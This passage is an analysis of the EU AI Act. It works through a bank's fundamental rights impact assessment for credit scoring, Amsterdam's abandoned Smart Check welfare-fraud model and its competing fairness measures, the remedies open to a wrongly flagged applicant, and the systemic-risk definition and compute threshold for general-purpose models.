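The research guide differs mainly in who reads the result. It has one questionnaire for researchers and another for the ethics experts who review their proposals, and the experts' checklist includes requesting an assessment if a proposal lacks one. An applicant who rates everything "low" therefore has to convince someone outside the project who can delay the funding, which no deployer has to do under Article 27. The guide also has a worked case study and examples of possible harm for 35 articles of the Charter, including credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, which it connects with consumer protection.

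The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a broader method called HUDERIA, which its committee on AI adopted in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. HUDERIA covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. It starts with a context analysis, which can lead assessors to conclude that AI is wrong for the task. Involving affected people is another of its four main parts, along with an impact assessment and a mitigation plan.

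It also counts the number of people affected towards severity, whereas the Catalan model counts it towards likelihood. Under both methods, a careless assessor could therefore rate a grave harm too low because it affects a small minority.

Public authorities can also use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which divides the assessment into five phases and includes a questionnaire.

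There is little evidence yet on how well any of this works. The Catalan group tried its model on four real systems, in education, staff management, cancer treatment and services for older people. According to Rijo, the Politecnico di Torino concluded that the procedure could do without long checklists, which is encouraging for organisations that fear the paperwork. However, the professor who led the work belongs to that university, and the conclusion concerns only how convenient the method is. A better test would have several teams rate the same system independently, compare their ratings, and later check whether the harms they predicted occurred.

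### The official questionnaire

The AI Office's template will in effect be compulsory. Article 27(5) describes it as a help for deployers, but Article 27(3) requires them to submit the completed template to the authority. The European Commission's notice accompanying the draft, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, confirms that deployers will have to use the final version.

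The AI Office wrote the draft template with help from FRA. Its questions follow Article 27(1) and cover the process, the period and frequency of use, the people affected, the risks, the human oversight and the response to harm. An explanatory notice sets out who must do the assessment and when, and how this duty relates to the provider's obligations. Where relevant, the template must let deployers refer to their data protection assessment. The Commission plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

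Article 27 requires a deployer to identify specific risks but not to rank them, so a deployer can answer questions about the six elements without rating anything. The Catalan and research methods therefore remain useful. A bank could assess its risks with the Catalan tables and enter the results under the fourth element. But two banks that use different methods, or none, could still submit similar forms in which "moderate" risk has different meanings.

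The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions had put public consultation on the template first among its ten recommendations (ENNHRI, 2025). The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test the draft on one of their own systems. If too many apply, it will select a mix of sectors, sizes and member states. Volunteers are likely to be more conscientious than the average deployer, so the test may show whether the questions are clear, but it will be weaker evidence of how a reluctant organisation would answer them.

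### A bank's credit-scoring system

Suppose a regional bank that receives 8,000 home loan applications a year wants to buy an AI system to score them. The system uses each applicant's income, debts and two years of account transactions, and the bank plans to refuse anyone who scores below 40 unless a loan officer objects.

The bank completes the first two elements in an afternoon by describing how an application moves from the website to the officer's desk and recording that it will score every application for the next three years.

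The third takes more thought, because "applicants" would be correct but too broad to be useful. The bank looks for people whose circumstances differ from those of its usual customers. It finds several groups, including young adults, people who live on disability benefits, and 400 applicants a year who moved to the country in the past three years, few of whom have a local credit record.

To identify the risks, the bank runs the system on last year's applications, all of which loan officers had decided themselves. The system would have refused 240 of the 400 newcomers (60%) and 1,900 of the 7,600 other applicants (25%). At the 25% rate, it would have refused 100 newcomers, so about 140 more households would have been refused a loan, even though newcomers who borrowed from the bank in earlier years repaid as reliably as everyone else. The system probably treats an empty credit record as a bad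 one. Many of the newcomers belong to ethnic minorities, so this may be indirect discrimination.

The bank now rates the risk to five rights. For brevity, this example uses a simpler rule than the published tables. Likelihood is the higher of probability and exposure, and severity is the higher of gravity and effort. The overall level is the severity, lowered by one step if the likelihood is low or medium.

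| Right and risk | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to reverse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination: the system marks newcomers down | High | Very high | High | Very high | Very high |
| Data protection: it reads more transactions than it needs | High | Very high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Private life: staff see payments unrelated to the loan | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
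| Consumer protection: refusal letters give no usable reason | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Effective remedy: complaints take too long to change a refusal | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Medium |

In the first row, exposure is very high because the system lowers the score of nearly every newcomer. An assessor who compared the 400 newcomers with all 8,000 applicants could have rated exposure low, so the bank should record which group it used for comparison. The effort is very high because a household that gets its loan six weeks late may lose the home to another buyer.

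The bank can't retrain the system. It reports the problem to the provider and meanwhile has officers decide the newcomers' applications using employment contracts, rent payments and foreign credit records instead of the score. The 400 applications take half an hour each, or 200 hours a year. Last year the officers refused 110 of them, close to the general rate, so the ratings for probability and exposure both fall to low.

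However, the overall level falls only to high, because a wrong refusal would still be just as hard to reverse. The bank therefore also promises a second decision within two working days, before most sellers would give up on a buyer. This lowers the effort needed to reverse a wrong refusal to medium. Gravity is still high, so the severity is now high. Since the likelihood is low, the overall level is medium.

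For the fifth element, the bank names the officers who may overrule the system and gives them time to do so. For the sixth, it sets up a complaints address and commits to stop using the score if the refusal rates diverge again. Article 27 does not require this commitment, but it gives the supervisor something definite to check. The bank sends the completed template to the supervisor and can then start using the score.

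A year later, a new factory brings 1,000 newcomers to the bank instead of 400. The officers fall behind and start looking at the score to save time. The groups are the same, but the oversight no longer works as described, so the bank has to update its assessment. Under Article 27(2), the update depends on the bank itself noticing the change, which it will do only if somebody still compares the refusal rates.

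### What an average would hide

If the bank had turned its first ratings into numbers, with 1 for low and 4 for very high, the five rights would have scored 4, 2, 1, 2 and 2, for an average of 2.2, or roughly "medium". If it had then relied on that average and acted only on high risks, it would have launched the system unchanged, harming about 140 households a year.

After the mitigation, the average falls only to 1.8, which still rounds to medium, even though the most serious problem has dropped by two levels.

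Averaging also makes it possible to lower the score by adding rights that are barely affected. If the bank had examined five more rights, such as freedom of religion and academic freedom, and rated each of them low, the first average would have fallen from 2.2 to 1.6, although nothing would have changed for the newcomers. With a separate level for each right, the longer list would not have changed the "very high" in the first row.

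A manager who has to approve forty systems might still want one figure for each. The highest level found for any right would be a better choice than the average, since it at least reflects the worst problem. But it would not show how many other rights are nearly as badly affected, so the manager would need the table anyway.

### Box-ticking or a useful routine?

Critics of impact assessments fear that organisations will fill in the form after they have decided to buy the system. According to *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026), the football club FC Barcelona rated 14 of the 17 risks in a data protection assessment as low and still received a fine under Article 35 of the GDPR. One case cannot show how common such assessments are, but it does show that low ratings may not satisfy an authority. However, the GDPR expressly provides for fines for breaches of Article 35.

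Software and templates could make the problem worse. Software makes the weakest assessment look as neat as the best, and a provider could give its customers suggested answers. If every bank pasted in the same paragraph about possible bias, the supervisor would have a complete set of forms but couldn't tell from them which bank was refusing newcomers.

FRA's interviews suggest that few organisations now ask these questions, which is the argument for a fixed procedure. A form that requires the bank to name the affected groups makes it harder to write only "applicants", and a separate row for each right makes it harder to review only privacy. Even a careless answer has some value as a record. If the bank writes that newcomers face no particular risk, a rejected applicant's lawyer or an equality body can later compare that statement with the refusal rates.

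The procedure is worth having for that reason, but it would not have uncovered the bank's problem by itself. The bank found the problem by running the system on 8,000 old applications and comparing the results by group, but Article 27 does not require deployers to test anything. A bank that skipped the test could have written "possible bias against some applicants", rated the risk low and met all six elements on paper.

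While the questionnaire is still a draft, the AI Office could reduce this risk by adding a question about the evidence behind each stated risk. A deployer that had run no tests would have to say so to the authority. A small town's welfare office might have neither the data nor a statistician, so its honest answer may be "none", and the authority would know where to look first.

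## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a machine-learning model to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The Act's high-risk duties did not apply yet, but the city did much of what they will require. It also compared the model's errors between groups of applicants, which the Article 27 impact assessment does not require. A few years earlier, the Dutch government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles and then wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

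The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in June 2025. Amsterdam complied immediately with their request for code and documents. Elsewhere, Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get such material. Rotterdam admitted that it had never tested whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

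### The design

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and visit the applicant's home unannounced, all of which can delay the first payment. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. The city planned to eventually replace the caseworker's first screening with Smart Check, its welfare-fraud model, so that it would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

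The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which lets staff see how much each factor adds to a score. It used 15 factors, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid factors that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

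Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which meant it could learn the prejudices of the people who had carried them out. The city admitted that deciding which cases had been "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

The city described its safeguards in *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register. It had assessed the effects on data protection and human rights, and it trained staff not to trust the score too much. One employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission approved the project.

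### The clients' council objects

City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. On the council's advice, they reduced the number of factors in the model and removed age. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council identified variables that could lead to discrimination. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. It wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

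Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council was too emotional ever to agree. But the council made a legal argument in its letter, because proportionality is part of the Charter's test for limiting rights. Comparing groups could not have answered that argument, since a model that wrongly flagged 20% of every group would treat them equally and might still be disproportionate.

The city replied that it already investigated applicants and that better screening would mean fewer investigations. That argument depended on the model outperforming the caseworkers.

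### One model, four measures

In May 2022 the city ran its first model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing such a system, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

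"More likely to wrongly flag" can mean several things. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each apply for welfare. In the first group 200 applications contain a serious error, and in the second 100 do. A model flags half of the applications with serious errors in each group, and half of its flags are right. It therefore flags 200 people in the first group, 100 of them wrongly, and 100 in the second, 50 of them wrongly. The table compares these results with Lighthouse Reports' figures for the city's original model.

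| Measure | Invented: first group | Invented: second group | Smart Check: non-Dutch | Smart Check: Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 20% | 10% | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 50% | 50% | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 10% | 5% | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of innocent people whom the model flags | 12.5% | 5.6% | 43.9% | 25.9% |

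The invented model treats both groups alike by the second measure, because a flag is equally reliable in each, but not by the fourth, because an innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. With Smart Check, the group that fared worse depended on the measure. A flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong, but an innocent non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be flagged.

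This follows from arithmetic. If *p* is the share of true cases in a group, *r* the share of those cases that the model finds, and *v* the share of its flags that are right, then:

Share of innocent people flagged = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *r*

In the invented example, *r* and *v* are both one half in both groups, so only *p* differs. The result is 0.2/0.8 × 0.5 = 12.5% for the first group and 0.1/0.9 × 0.5 = 5.6% for the second. The two figures can match only if *r* or *v* differs between the groups, or if the model flags no one wrongly.

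The developers could equalise the risk to innocent people by wrongly flagging about 113 people in the second group instead of 50. That would help nobody in the first group, and only 31% of the second group's flags would then be right. Reducing the errors in the first group would be better, but that takes a more accurate model.

The formula also assumes that *p* is accurate. Smart Check's figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation, but city staff made those judgements. If they had been quicker to call a migrant's mistake serious, discrimination would account for part of the difference, and the calculation would not reveal it.

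Amsterdam chose the third measure, wrong flags as a share of the whole group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the second as too concerned with efficiency. The choice is defensible, but it made the gap look smaller than the fourth measure would have. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, while among innocent applicants they were 70% more likely. The third measure also counts people whose applications did contain serious errors, who can't be wrongly flagged.

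### Reweighting and the live pilot

The team tried to correct the model by reweighting the training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to everyone else. This weakened the link the model had learned between deserving investigation and factors associated with non-Western nationality.

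The correction worked on the old applications, where the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The disparity also grew for full-time parents, whom the original model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city had corrected only for nationality and did not check parenthood in its bias analysis.

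A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between groups at once, but no model can close all of them as long as the groups differ in their share of true cases. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one bias always increases another.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. Checking every such combination soon becomes impossible. Dividing 1,600 applicants by gender, nationality, parenthood and three age bands gives 24 groups of about 67 people. If the model flagged 7% of them, each group would contain about five flagged people, too few to show a pattern.

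The city ran almost 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in mid-2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

The model produced extra flags because its threshold suited the training cases, more than half of which had been worth investigating. That threshold was too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If 800 women and 800 men applied and the model wrongly flagged 61 women and 50 men, the difference would be 22%, but even an unbiased model would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. If the counts were 330 women and 270 men,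 chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Accounts also differ on whether the city had a proper comparison for the model. The Pulitzer Center story describes an employee reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with during the pilot.

### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing but conceded that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. A longer test might have settled the statistical question but exposed more applicants to needless investigations. By the time the project ended, the city had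 spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city describes the project more favourably on its research platform, saying that the pilot had positive results on the chosen metrics and that the project ended because of the city council's concerns. The journalists' account is more convincing because it is based on totals that the city calculated for them. However, the journalists never saw individual records, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

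The city last changed Smart Check's public entry in the Algorithm Register in September 2025. The entry lists the model as out of use but still includes the claims that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff do. It does not mention that the pilot contradicted both claims.

After the pilot, the city returned to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept, and the ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Chen's question is fair, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. But the model had lost its main justification. If it led to more investigations without finding errors more reliably, the extra intrusion was unnecessary,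 and the city had good reason to stop even if the model's bias was partly due to chance.

### Which inequality does the law forbid?

EU equality law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), even the simple set of rules that the Dutch student-finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 contributed to indirect discrimination.

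Smart Check did not use nationality or gender, so the likely issue was indirect discrimination. Each of the four measures could be evidence of a disadvantage. A lawyer for non-Dutch applicants would point to the 43.9% of innocent people whom the original model flagged, and the city's lawyer would reply that its flags on those applicants were right more often. A court would have to decide which comparison matters for the harm in question. An innocent person's risk of being flagged seems the better comparison when the harm is a needless home visit, but the reliability of a flag might matter more if the city used it to cut someone's benefit.

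Even then, the statistics would cover only part of the legal test. The court would still have to ask whether the screening was necessary, the issue the clients' council raised in its objection. No fixed percentage separates a lawful gap from an unlawful one in every case.

The result of a fairness test also depends on which groups are compared. Amsterdam corrected the model for nationality, but a test by nationality counts a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco as Dutch. A model could therefore pass that test and still disadvantage people of a particular ethnic origin.

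Amsterdam published a *Fairness Handbook* in 2022, and Dutch ministries have issued others. Yet *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), from Eindhoven University of Technology, observes that lawyers and data scientists are still often unsure how far fairness measurements overlap with the legal test.

### What the Act requires on bias

A model like Smart Check would almost certainly be high-risk under the Act, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. The exemption would not apply because the model profiles applicants. The city built the model itself, so it would be both provider and deployer.

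Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. It must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is meant to be used on.

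An inspector could have used the last two requirements to question a training set in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation. But Article 10 does not specify a fairness measure or an acceptable gap. The provider must choose its metrics and thresholds before testing, as Amsterdam did when it chose to measure the share of wrong flags. The reweighted model performed well by that measure until the city tried it on new applications. The city could therefore have presented sound documentation on bias before launch for a model that then failed in use. The Act allows testing in real-world conditions but does not generally require it, although providers must monitor their systems after launch.

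To find bias, a provider may need data on the same characteristics that it keeps out of the model. Data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, health and religion. Gender, age and nationality are not among them, so Amsterdam could compare groups by those characteristics without special permission. A test by ethnic origin or disability, however, needs a separate legal basis.

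The new Article 4a supplies one. It replaces the rule in Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. Deployers, and providers of other AI systems and models, may now use such data too, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that could cause serious harm or discrimination. Recital 9 of the Digital Omnibus gives the example of risk-scoring tools for permits and licences. The permission already applies, so developers can test for bias before the high-risk duties start.

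They must meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective
- technical limits prevent reuse, and the data have state-of-the-art protection, including pseudonymisation
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it
- no other party receives or gains access to the data
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
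- its records explain why it needed the data

The first condition may lead to disputes. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* proposes detecting bias without demographic data by having software search for groups that an algorithm treats differently. If that works well enough, a city is not allowed to use ethnic data at all. But someone still has to find out whether the people in such a group share a protected characteristic, and that may be impossible without the data.

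The ban on sharing protects applicants' privacy but makes outside checks harder. The journalists worked around a similar restriction by designing tests that Amsterdam ran on its own computers, and the city gave them only the totals. An auditor could do the same, as long as the organisation under audit runs the tests honestly. Article 4a also creates no duty to look for bias, so a deployer that does not want to know whether its system is biased can choose not to use the data.

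### What could a wrongly flagged applicant do?

Suppose a city uses a model like Smart Check once the high-risk duties apply. A woman applies for welfare and the model wrongly flags her. Investigators read her bank statements and visit her home, and six weeks later the city grants the benefit.

She can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, which lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement do so. She does not need to show that the model harmed her. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but Article 85 does not entitle her to a decision on her own case.

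Article 86 gives people the right to have the deployer explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The final decision in her case was favourable, as it will be for many people whom the model wrongly flags. The city could argue that the flag was only internal advice, but she could reply that opening an investigation is itself a decision with significant effects. The *SCHUFA* judgment (2023) would help her by analogy, because the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision under data protection law where lenders relied heavily on it.

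An explanation could expose a mistake in an individual case. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights organisation, gives the example of an applicant who once had too much money to qualify but no longer does, so her file is accurate only if the municipality has updated it. The explanation would probably not show her that the model wrongly flags women more often than men, because that pattern appears only in data about many applicants.

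An equality body could look for it by using its power under Article 77 to request documents through the market surveillance authority, which can demand them from the city. The Digital Omnibus removed the words that limited this power to the high-risk uses in Annex III. Equality bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to ask an organisation directly. If the documents do not show whether someone has broken fundamental rights law, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system, provided it is high-risk. Article 77 may be the Act's most useful provision for the woman, but she can't invoke it herself, and confidentiality rules may prevent the equality body from passing the documents on to her.

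The city might answer that it had met every requirement and point to its documented metric and good test results. Article 82, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, covers that situation. If the authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights, it must require the operator to remove the risk. It must first consult the relevant rights body, and the Commission then reviews whether the measure is justified.

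A provider therefore can't rely on its chosen metric as a complete defence. But Article 82 gives the authority no more guidance than Article 10 gives the provider on how large a gap is too large. An authority that orders changes to a compliant system must expect the operator to challenge the order, so it would need strong evidence. A pilot of 1,600 applications might not provide it.

None of these provisions gives the woman compensation, so she would have to seek it under other law, such as national equality law. Under the EU's equality directives, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that it did not discriminate. Error rates by gender could be such facts, if the city had calculated them and she could obtain them.

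## The definition of systemic risk and the computing threshold

The only people Smart Check could wrongly flag were welfare applicants in Amsterdam. The most capable general-purpose models can do harm on a much larger scale, so the Act gives their providers extra duties. The Act's definition of systemic risk and a threshold for training computation determine which models these duties cover.

### From banks to platforms

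The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. When a bank fails, the banks that lent it money may fail too, and worried customers of healthy banks may withdraw their savings. Economists who studied the bank runs of the 1930s therefore distinguished the breakdown of a whole system from the failure of one of its parts (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, 2026). In 2010 the EU defined systemic risk in finance as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy.

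The danger a bank poses to others therefore depends heavily on its connections. When regulators single out individual banks for stricter rules, they consider how many obligations link each bank to other institutions and how easily others could take over its work, as well as its size.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does not define systemic risk. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess four kinds of risk:

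- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

Under the Digital Services Act, the number of users determines which companies have to act, and a list of risks sets out what they have to look for. A platform with 44 million users can spread the same falsehood as one with 46 million, and the law does not define the risk as specific to the larger one. The AI Act, by contrast, makes the type of model part of the definition of systemic risk.

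### What counts as a systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

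The hardest word to interpret in the definition is "specific". Hacker and colleagues find three ways to read this requirement, which lead to different results for a language model that rates women's CVs lower than men's.

| What the law could require | Would the biased ratings count? |
|---|---|
| Only the most advanced models pose this type of risk | No, because older models are biased too |
| The level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models | Only if those models cause significantly more harm |
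| The risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if others share it | Yes, because writing text would be such a capability |

Hacker and colleagues would have preferred the broadest reading but conclude that the level of risk is decisive. Recital 110 links systemic risk to increasing capabilities, and the Act's general definition of risk, which combines probability and severity, also allows for degrees. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computation, which would make little sense if every model that writes text had such capabilities.

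A risk that is equally high in every model is therefore not systemic. This makes hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, hard to classify. In one study that Hacker and colleagues cite, the rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4. But the newer model's errors might be more convincing. If, hypothetically, users acted on one in ten of the older model's errors and one in five of the newer model's, harmful errors per 100 answers would rise from 4 to 5.8. A provider would need real figures on how often users act on errors to know whether the risk was systemic.

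The evidence on discrimination is also mixed. Some training methods have reduced explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. Hacker and colleagues still count large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, partly because the most advanced models are more widely used. That reasoning is doubtful, because companies may choose a model for reasons other than its capabilities, such as a low price or its inclusion in their office software. Environmental harm may fit the definition better than discrimination or false statements do, since energy use generally grows with model size.

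The market condition could exclude other harms. A biased hiring model meets even a purely economic test, because it keeps employers from finding the best candidates. A model that falsely claims private individuals committed crimes may not meet that test, although it violates their rights. Hacker and colleagues prefer to understand the Union market as a legal order that includes fundamental rights. The definition partly supports this reading because it names harm to rights as a possible cause of market impact, but it still requires a market impact. They want the legislators to delete the condition, and point out that the Digital Services Act has the same legal basis but no such condition.

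The value chain runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. If 300 hiring tools use the same biased model, the risk clearly spreads along this chain. It is less clear whether the definition covers someone who plans an attack with the developer's own chatbot, because no other company's product is involved. However, the definition only requires that the risk can spread, and other products that use the model would offer the same help.

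### How a model enters the category

Under *Article 51*, on the European Commission's website, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. *Recital 111*, on the same website, calls computation one of the "relevant approximations" for capability and the figure an "initial threshold".

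A model that crosses the line goes through the procedure in Article 52:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they can often do this before training ends.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk.
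3. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays in the category. Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

It is unclear how far a provider can rely on its safeguards to show that its model poses no systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk, since one of the most advanced models might have near-perfect safeguards and pose no real systemic risk. The possibility of rebuttal supports this view, because rebuttal would be pointless if the capabilities always implied the risk. Under Recital 111, however, a model with such capabilities "should be considered to present systemic risks".

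The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models seem to leave providers little room to argue that safeguards keep a model from posing systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the provider has to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk. Relying on capabilities is more cautious because users sometimes find ways around safeguards, and anyone who obtains the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) can try to remove the safeguards.

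The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Under the criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the legal text, it must consider the number of parameters, the training data and the computation used in training. It must also consider the types of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two criteria, which concern reach, are the number of registered end users and the impact on the internal market. The law presumes that impact to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model.

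Reaching 10,000 business users meets only one criterion, so it does not automatically put a model in the category. The annex does not weight the criteria, so two officials could agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether to designate it. A provider that objects can request a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

### Counting the operations

Developers train a language model on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a rough estimate:

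Training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The table applies it to four invented models, all of which start with 15 trillion tokens of text.

| Model | Calculation | FLOP | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| 405 billion parameters | 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| 600 billion parameters, with 40 billion in use for each token | 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
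| 70 billion parameters, with further training on 10 trillion tokens that the model wrote | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> + 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> + 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |

The largest model, with 600 billion parameters, needs the least computation because it uses only a fraction of them at a time. Many developers now build models this way to save money.

The 70-billion-parameter model exceeds the threshold only after its developer trains it on practice answers that it generated. Generating the answers takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on them takes six. Both count because Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other methods meant to improve the model before release. Computation after release does not count, although many models give better answers when they use more computation to reason.

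Developers can also estimate the total from their hardware. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and training uses 40% of that capacity, the training run reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about 29 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, this would cost about $14 million.

The guidelines accept an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30%. The actual compute for the model in the last row could therefore be 0.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is below the threshold. An error of that size would not move the model with 405 billion parameters across the threshold.

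### Copies and modified models

A developer might try to avoid the threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers (distillation) or by storing the large model's parameters less precisely (quantisation). Technology's Legal Edge explains that, for the lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP that helps to identify general-purpose models, the guidelines require providers to include the computation used for the original model. If the same method applies at 10<sup>25</sup>, even a small and fairly weak copy of the 405-billion-parameter model would start at 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This makes the threshold harder to avoid but makes computation a less reliable indicator of capability.

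Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An insurer that fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens of its own documents uses about 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a tenth of one percent of the original, and so does not take on the model provider's duties.

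The rule spares many customers from duties they could hardly meet, because they know little about how the developer trained the model. But a short round of fine-tuning can remove safeguards, so the amount of computation used is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is.

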